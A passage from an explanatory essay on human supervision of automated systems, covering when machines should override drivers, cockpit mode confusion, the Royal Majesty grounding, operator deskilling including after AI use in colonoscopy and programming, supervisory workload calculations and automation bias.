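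It is hard to conclude from these cases that either service had the better policy, because they are a handful of disasters from two different wars, with no count of how often each policy prevented one. They do suggest that a short deadline makes a crew fall back on what it already expects, whether that expectation comes from the machine or from an intelligence warning.

### When the machine should have the last word

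If a person cannot respond in time, the machine could decide instead. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and the American engineer Thomas Sheridan have argued, using probabilities, that designers are sometimes right to allow this, even if they believe humans should be in command.

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, considers drivers who fail to do something necessary, such as braking, or do something dangerous, such as changing lanes into another car. An assistance system that detects the error can warn the driver or act itself. A warning leaves her in charge, which fits the international Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control at all times. But she may be distracted, have too little time, or dismiss the warning for a reason that seems sensible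 but is wrong. Inagaki concludes that the system should be allowed to take over on its own initiative in such cases.

A simplified calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let q be the probability that the danger is real when the system concludes that the driver is failing to deal with it. After a warning, she responds in time with probability r, and automatic braking prevents the crash with probability s. A crash does harm H, needless braking does harm h, and a needless warning does none. The expected harm is then

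warning only: q(1 − r)H

automatic braking: q(1 − s)H + (1 − q)h.

Automatic braking is better than a warning if q(s − r)H is greater than (1 − q)h. Suppose that q is 0.9, s is 0.95, H is 100 and h is 10. If the driver has so little time that r is only 0.2, the expected harm is 72 with a warning and 5.5 with automatic braking. If she has enough time to be as reliable as the brakes, the expected harm with a warning falls to 4.5, slightly less than with automatic braking. More time raises r, and the advantage of automatic braking shrinks as r approaches s.

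The argument therefore assumes that the system can assess both the traffic and the driver well, that it has a safe action to take, and that acting needlessly does much less harm than failing to act. Emergency braking often meets these conditions, but firing at an unidentified aircraft may not. If the aircraft is as likely to be friendly as hostile, and shooting down a friend is as bad as letting an enemy through, then q is 0.5, h equals H, and automatic fire can never do better than a warning, however slow the crew is.

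Inagaki distinguishes two ways of giving a machine authority: soft protection, where the driver can override the system's action, as in the HAVEit cars, and hard protection, where the driver cannot. He notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it may not stop all their errors.

The same calculation can compare soft and hard protection. Suppose that under soft protection the driver cancels needless braking in time with probability v, and wrongly cancels necessary braking with probability w. Hard protection does less harm if qswH is greater than (1 − q)vh. With the braking figures above, and with v and w both at 0.05, allowing an override prevents 0.05 units of harm and causes about 4.3. If the emergency is too short for her to cancel anything, v and w are both zero and the choice makes no difference to safety. Soft protection then leaves her with only formal authority.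 The balance shifts toward soft protection when the system is less accurate, because the driver has more errors to catch, or when the action takes longer, because she has more time to catch them.

Regulators have worried that drivers will stop paying attention if the car rescues them. For that reason, when Inagaki was writing, Japanese cars used automatic braking to reduce the damage from a collision instead of trying to avoid it. Inagaki replies that people rely too much on a system when they gain something by doing so. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, offers such a gain because it frees a driver's attention for long stretches. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, which is too short for her to do anything useful with the effort she saves, or to step in if the system fails. Inagaki therefore expects that she will not rely on it to save her life.

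This reply covers only the seconds in which the brakes are working. If a driver expects the car to brake for her and so reads messages throughout a journey, she gains something on every trip, long before any emergency. Finding out whether drivers do this requires observing them, because applying Inagaki's framework to the emergency alone cannot settle it.

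## Seeing what the system is doing

Extra time helps a supervisor only if she can tell that something is wrong. Observability covers what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. According to the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, these are the questions pilots most often ask about their automation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of studies for NASA, add a fourth, "How did we get into that mode?" A mode is a setting that determines how a system behaves and what its controls do.

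More data does not necessarily answer these questions. Suppose the waterworks gives its technician graphs of the pump speed, the past day's doses and the chlorine level according to the drifting sensor. The graphs would be consistent with each other, because the software sets the dose and the pump speed from that one sensor. She would learn more from a single reading from a separate sensor. She also needs an expectation to compare it with, as Billings argued, because without one she could look at the right number and learn nothing from it. A NASA review of pilot monitoring describes the task as making sense of a situation, not as scanning instruments.

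To correct a fault she has seen, a supervisor also needs directability, the ability to redirect the automation. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, the safety researchers Dekker and Woods (2024) argue that supervisors need ways to do this before they resort to full manual control, which becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as the automation does more of the work.

One crew that Sarter and Woods heard from knew what their aircraft was doing but could not change it. During the final descent, air traffic control suddenly told them to stay at their current altitude and turn left 90 degrees. The automation was in its approach mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway. The pilots tried to select one mode to hold the altitude and another to turn the aircraft, but neither engaged. The only override that worked was to switch off all the automatic flight systems and take over everything at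 once, close to the ground.

### Pilots and their flight management systems

That report came from a survey of pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300. The plane's flight management system can follow a programmed route with little further input, and small labels on the pilots' displays show which modes are active. Sarter and Woods sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand.

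Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high. The pilots' descriptions are more informative. One crew had leveled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instruction but left the original plan of 31,000 feet in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have begun descending. By the time the crew had worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

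Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours with this kind of automation, and six were finishing their training on it. Most managed routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty. They did much worse when the researchers tested whether they understood what the automation was doing or would do next.

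| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Which two main mode labels to expect during takeoff | 5 |
| At what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the descent | 3 |

The takeoff question was difficult because below 64 knots the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, though three of them knew about it when asked directly. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge: facts a person can recite but does not apply when they matter. The question about the approach mode tested directability, and seven pilots could not name any way to leave the mode.

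Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of the loss on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display.

The experiment cannot show how often pilots lose track of the automation in ordinary service, because Sarter and Woods chose events they expected to cause trouble. They also tested some of the pilots' knowledge by asking questions, and a pilot who forgets a step in an answer might remember it when the levers move. But one pilot commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and the results suggest that routine flying can leave such gaps undetected for years.

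### Modes that change by themselves

Automation is especially hard to follow when it makes an indirect mode change, switching modes without a matching instruction from the pilot. This can happen when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or nears an unsafe speed. For example, a pilot may tell the system to climb at a fixed rate that is too high for the aircraft to maintain its speed. The system then switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply although nobody has touched the controls. The survey produced 28 reports of surprises from such changes.

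A pilot can also trigger a mode change without meaning to. Before a crash at Bangalore, India, in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Doing so then also activated a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the automation maintains speed by descending. Sarter and Woods think that the pilot did not expect a mode change and so may not have checked the label. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

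Different modes can also look alike. On one aircraft, the same small display shows either a vertical speed, such as 2,500 feet per minute, or a descent angle, such as 2.5 degrees, and the two look almost the same. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches by setting a descent angle. On one approach, an experimenter activated the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect this before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

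Some pilots miss a wrong mode because they never look at the label, while others look but do not realize what it means. An eye-tracking experiment with 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007, helps distinguish these cases. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the hour-long simulated flight, during which the researchers falsified some mode labels to see whether the pilots noticed.

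In another part of the flight, the aircraft was in a mode that would keep it at cruising altitude when it was time to descend. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure beforehand that the aircraft was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. A brighter label might have helped the other seven notice the mode, but the nine who looked at the label needed to know what it implied.

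### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the US transport accident investigators' report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB, 1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This estimate did not account for wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship west.

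The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second. Its small screen then showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite position. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its switch for a loud external alarm. The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a position to send blanks or stop transmitting. So the map on the main console kept showing the ship on its planned track.

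The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, but it could not detect this fault. It worked by comparing the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and sounded if they were more than 200 meters apart. Let x be the ship's true position and d its drift since the autopilot last accepted a position from the receiver. With a working receiver, the difference is

x − (x − d) = d.

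Without satellites, the receiver's position was wrong by the ship's entire drift, D. The autopilot's estimate was wrong by the same amount, since it started from the receiver's position and used the same compass and speed log. The difference was then

(x − D) − (x − D) = 0.

The alarm would have stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, an independent navigation system that uses radio stations on land. Comparing the two systems could have exposed the error early. Near Bermuda, the officers expected them to agree to within a mile. The ship was about 17 nautical miles off its track after some 33 hours, an average drift of about half a knot. If the drift was steady, the gap between the systems would have exceeded a mile after about two hours.

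The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart, the map and the receiver's screen all showed the same position because they shared one source. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the crew was not deliberately cross-checking the two.

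As the ship approached land, the evidence outside began to contradict the map. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the one marking the entrance to Boston's shipping lanes, but did not confirm by eye which buoy it was. It was probably a different one, about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer, who took over the watch, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but he took no action. The depth alarm was still at its harbor setting of zero. At its usual setting of three meters, it might have alerted him as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket.

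None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, their lack of training in it, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. GPS failures on earlier voyages had also misled the crew. The map had jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded, so they had reason to think a failure would be obvious.

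The officers had the authority to override the autopilot, a working control for doing so, and more than a day to use it. When the ship veered unexpectedly a few minutes before the grounding, the second officer immediately switched to manual steering.

### Wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods see accidents of this kind as examples of the general risk of automation that is wrong, strong and silent. Automation is wrong when its model of the world does not match the world. They take this idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine does what would be right if its model were accurate, but it cannot detect whether it is. Automation is strong when it has the authority to act by itself, and silent when it gives people too little feedback about what it is doing. Dekker and Woods add that it is often difficult to direct.

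The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot silently steered the ship off course for a day and a half, but it was easy to switch off. Dekker and Woods's main case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had not been told about the system that pushed the nose down.

Whether the automation failed in such a case depends on what counts as part of it. On the ship, the receiver switched to dead reckoning as its designers intended, and the autopilot followed the positions it received. An engineer who looks only at the steering software could say it worked. Dekker and Woods include the sensors, the alerts and the means of supervision. By that standard, the system failed when it lost its satellite signal without making this clear to the people in charge.

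Dekker and Woods want designers to treat this kind of misbehavior as a top-level failure in every risk analysis. Some people see each accident as a basic design error with its own engineering fix, such as a second sensor. Dekker and Woods answer that similar accidents keep happening in different industries. Others find, in hindsight, an escape the crew could have taken, and conclude that the system doesn't need to change. Dekker and Woods answer that analysts have time and knowledge the crew lacked.

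The *Royal Majesty* accident gives both reactions some support. The NTSB found that an alarm comparing independent receivers might have prevented it, and the second officer had several warnings and no emergency to distract him. But the alarm would protect only against bad positions, and more careful officers would still have had to doubt a map that had looked right all day. Dekker and Woods argue from accidents and earlier research, so their article does not establish how common the pattern is or how much their approach would reduce it. In a talk, Woods (2025) extended the warning to software agents, whose mistakes will have larger consequences as people delegate more authority to them. If people cannot understand such an agent's approval prompts, being asked for approval does not help them see what it is doing.

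### Making a hidden fault visible

Sarter and Woods's simplest remedy is to have fewer modes. Where a system needs many, they suggest announcing changes by sound or touch, because pilots already have a lot to watch. They also propose a display that shows the instructions the automation has received, what it has done and what it will do next if nothing changes. Another option is a forcing function, which prevents a person from continuing until a problem has been corrected, but the system then needs information about what the person intends. For example, a pilot who selects a lower altitude may want to descend immediately or only to set a new target. Sarter and Woods acknowledged that researchers had barely begun the work needed to support practical advice on such aids.

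The NTSB was more concrete. It recommended that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them, and that position systems compare independent receivers and alert the crew when accuracy changes. It also concluded that the ship's console should have shown the status of critical equipment, so that officers would not have to walk to the chart room to check it.

Designers can also have a system explain its actions or show how certain it is. How much this helps depends on the fault. At Bangalore, the problem was the automation's state, and the crew could have learned what they needed to know from a plain message that selecting a lower altitude had started an open descent. On the *Royal Majesty*, an explanation of each course correction would have rested on the same false position as the correction. A certainty rating based on how well the two position estimates agreed would have been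 close to its maximum for the whole voyage. To catch that error, the officers needed evidence that did not come from the GPS receiver, such as a Loran-C position, the depth of the water or a buoy identified by eye.

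## Keeping the skill to take over

The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* could still steer the ship by hand when he switched off the autopilot. Other supervisors may switch off the automation and find they can no longer do its work. The waterworks technician last set a chlorine dose by hand years ago, so even if a second sensor revealed the fault, she might not know how much chlorine to add.

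*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of how operators lose the skill to take over. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Automation in these plants removes the daily practice that operators need to keep that skill. It also leaves them the hardest cases, because designers automate what they can and give operators the rest.

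An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process oscillate. This sense of timing fades without use, so an operator who has only monitored the process for years may be a beginner again. If a reading then looks odd, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last correction. She also takes over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than running it normally.

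Suppose the technician used to handle 200 disturbances a year by hand, 190 routine and 10 hard. She failed on 1% of the routine ones and 20% of the hard ones, or about four a year. Software then takes over the routine disturbances and never fails on them. If lack of practice doubles her failure rate on the hard ones to 40%, the waterworks still has four failures a year. The software makes the water safer only if her failure rate on the hard ones stays below about 40%.

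To take over, a supervisor must be able to judge when the system is wrong, diagnose what has gone wrong, and run the process by hand. If she can't judge when the system is wrong, she will have no reason to step in. These three abilities may fade at different rates.

Bainbridge expected operators to get worse at diagnosis because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and the less they use this knowledge, the harder it is to recall. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor responding to an alarm has no chance to prepare this way.

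Practice may not be enough to prepare a supervisor to judge the system. Companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. So the supervisor cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, only whether the results look acceptable.

### Pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took the automation away from 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practiced at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off. None still practiced navigating by radio beacon alone.

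The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. As they neared the airport without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed from their assigned course once in 48 chances and from their assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from course and strayed from altitude once, but the difference was not statistically significant. They sometimes flew worse with more help. When they had to abandon a landing, they missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32 with the flight director and twice out of 32 without it.

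Navigation without the flight management computer went much worse. Nearly all the pilots could tune the radio equipment and reach the beacon, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four never began descending to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

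The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces such failures.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

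Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they had trouble cross-checking, diagnosing and responding in time. Half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times before they resolved the airspeed problem. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the computer did on ordinary flights and so lost the skill. But a wandering mind during the test can also cause errors in pilots whose skill is intact. The experiment has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot measure decline directly. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer measured it by training pilots, keeping them from flying for four months and testing them again. The pilots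 still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

### Doctors after three months with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked in both periods.

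They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and in 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. When adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower after than before.

The study is observational and has no comparison group of centers that went without AI over the same months, so it cannot rule out other causes. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022. The centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell furthest at the centers where they had been highest, as would happen if unusually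 good results were returning to normal.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is higher than the later rate without AI (22.4%) but lower than the original rate (28.4%). Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But if AI helps at all, the lower rate with its help could equally mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

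Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors can still find adenomas but search less carefully, and retraining would be the wrong remedy.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single center for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms, and analyzed 4,712 patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but points out that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

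*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), the largest recent study, covered 139 US veterans' facilities. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI and fell slightly where they did not. That is good news for patients, but the study does not establish how well the doctors with AI would do if they lost it.

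### People who never learned the job by hand

Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for novices who never become good, as distinct from deskilling, which happens to experts who stop practicing. Casner and colleagues likewise warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying holds for pilots who once mastered the skill, and might not hold if airlines trained new pilots less thoroughly.

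Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how people learn when AI is available from the start. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

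The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Someone who supervises AI-written code needs that skill most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned it by getting stuck on errors and having to fix them. They typically ran into three errors, while those with AI ran into one.

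Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. The quiz also came right after a single short session, whereas people build professional skill over months or years.

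Other experiments had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people solved fraction problems, and about half had an AI assistant for the first 11. Everyone solved the last three alone, and those who had used the assistant did worse, as in the first experiment. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

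Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI earlier scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Most of those allowed to use AI had it explain things. The few who had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without it.

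Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on how well they did. A job that rewards finished work is more like the programmers' situation. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the researchers in both experiments compared ways of using AI only afterwards, so neither experiment proves that asking for explanations protects learning.

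Existing skill may help people learn from a system. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Similarly, only the stronger doctors improved in Okumura and colleagues' study. If this pattern is general, AI does least to train the people who most need training. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) adds that firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI does the routine work that used to train them. Nobody in such a firm loses a skill, but the firm may have no one who can take over from the AI once its seniors retire.

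### Practice, simulators and planted faults

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to have operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The evidence is mixed. The Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if they did lose skill, regular unaided work did not prevent it. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, recent practice made no significant difference to how well pilots flew by hand, but with only 16 pilots, who mostly flew well, the experiment was very unlikely to detect a difference.

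Practice also has to cover the skill that fades. To stay sharp, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew by hand while following the flight director. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough to maintain even the skill of reading the instruments, and it gives no practice in navigating. The waterworks would make the same mistake if its technician dosed by hand once a week but copied the software's recommended dose.

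A simulator lets people practice emergencies without danger. Bainbridge thought a crude simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, but that people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

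The pilots' results give her some support. Seven of them said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures. That would prepare pilots to recognize those failures but do little to help them diagnose a new one.

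An employer can also plant harmless faults in the live system to see whether the supervisor catches them. If the waterworks software makes one real error in 1,000 doses and the employer plants one in 100, the technician sees 11 times as many faults as before. But ten of every 11 are fake, and she may start to treat every odd dose as a test. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

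She argued for her warning but did not test it with planted faults. Casner and colleagues tested hidden failures only in a simulator, but the failures revealed which pilots did not cross-check their instruments. This supports using planted faults to find out who needs training, but does not establish that the faults themselves train anyone.

Bainbridge thought some processes should not rely on a person's skill at all. If stopping is simple and cheap, she thought, the system should shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

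## Workload and attention

Even a supervisor who has kept her skills can miss a fault because she is busy. A burst main can keep the waterworks technician on the telephone while the chlorine dose climbs. She may also miss the fault on a quiet night, because people are bad at watching for rare events. Her employer therefore cannot keep her attentive just by giving her less to do.

### How many systems one person can supervise

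Researchers who study teams of robots use a figure called fan-out to estimate how many of them one person can handle. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to put it right. The fan-out is

FO = NT / IT + 1.

If a delivery robot can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle six robots, a fan-out of six. While one robot runs alone, the supervisor can attend to the other five.

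This works only if the robots take turns perfectly. Six robots that each need 2 minutes in every 12 fill all of the supervisor's time, and each must run into trouble just as she finishes with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

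A robot may wait because the supervisor is dealing with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. Switching to a robot also takes time, because she has to remember where it was going and what she last told it to do. Cummings and Mitchell include that time in interaction time (IT) because they could not measure it separately.

Suppose the 10 and 2 minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random, following exponential distributions. With four robots, each then waits an average of about 1.3 minutes for its turn. Suppose also that the supervisor takes an average of 1.7 minutes to notice that a robot has stopped.

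| Delays counted | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 2 + 1 | 6 |
| Waiting for a turn | 10 / (2 + 1.3) + 1 | 4 |
| Waiting for a turn and going unnoticed | 10 / (2 + 1.3 + 1.7) + 1 | 3 |

The correction treats every minute a robot waits as a minute of the supervisor's work, even if she is idle. Cummings and Mitchell therefore present the result as a cautious upper limit, not a forecast.

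In one experiment, 12 people, most of them cadets or military officers, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Three people used each of four decision aids. In the harder of two sessions, counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator had not noticed that a drone was in trouble. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The most automated aid armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, but counting waiting time still lowered its estimated capacity by 36%.

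One aid, which flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, made matters worse. In quiet moments, operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule while drones already in trouble waited. Only three people used each aid, so the exact differences are uncertain, but designers have reason to be wary of trying to relieve a supervisor by giving her something else to monitor.

### Why a busy supervisor answers late

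Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and it would apply to someone who never tired. Suppose requests from many machines reach a control room at random, the supervisor answers them in order, and each takes her s minutes on average, again with exponential variation. If she is busy for a fraction ρ of her time, the average request waits

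s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

before she starts on it. With s at 2 minutes, the waits are as follows.

| Share of time busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 70% | 4.7 minutes | 33% |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 49% |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 70% |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 84% |

A supervisor who is busy 90% of the time has six free minutes in an hour. Requests come in bunches, and she can clear a backlog only in her free time, so one that builds up early in the shift may last for hours. If faults do harm within five minutes, 70% of them will have done so before she looks at them. Idle time lets a supervisor answer quickly, though a manager who sees her idle for a third of the shift may think she has room for more machines.

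Near the limit of her capacity, small changes in workload have large effects on waiting time. Removing one request in ten would leave her busy 81% of the time and cut the average wait from 18 minutes to 8.5. She could also take urgent requests first. If these are rare, each would wait an average of only 1.8 minutes while she finishes her current task. But this works only if she can recognize an urgent request before opening it, and it can't help with the drifting sensor at the waterworks, which sends no request.

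### When almost nothing happens

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded from such work that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm must do it. She then asked who would notice when the alarm failed.

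A bored supervisor will usually find something else to do, or her employer will give her other work. If the waterworks has its technician do the billing at night, she will stay awake, but the billing will draw her attention away from the screen. Because the billing always needs doing and the screen almost never shows a fault, she will look at the screen less and less.

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together two lines of research on this behavior, one on complacency and the other on automation bias. Complacency means people detect fewer malfunctions when automation does a task than when they do it by hand. Automation bias means they follow an automated recommendation, or take the lack of an alarm as a sign that all is well, despite evidence to the contrary. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to excessive, possibly unconscious, trust in the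 automation. Automation bias tends to be stronger when the system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it does not give a confidence level for each case. Workload and time pressure also affect it.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. Three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

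We can't tell from these figures whether the pilots failed to look at the instruments or looked and believed the checklist anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They find signs of the weak form in an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. When the software gave wrong advice on simple cases, the students followed it partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

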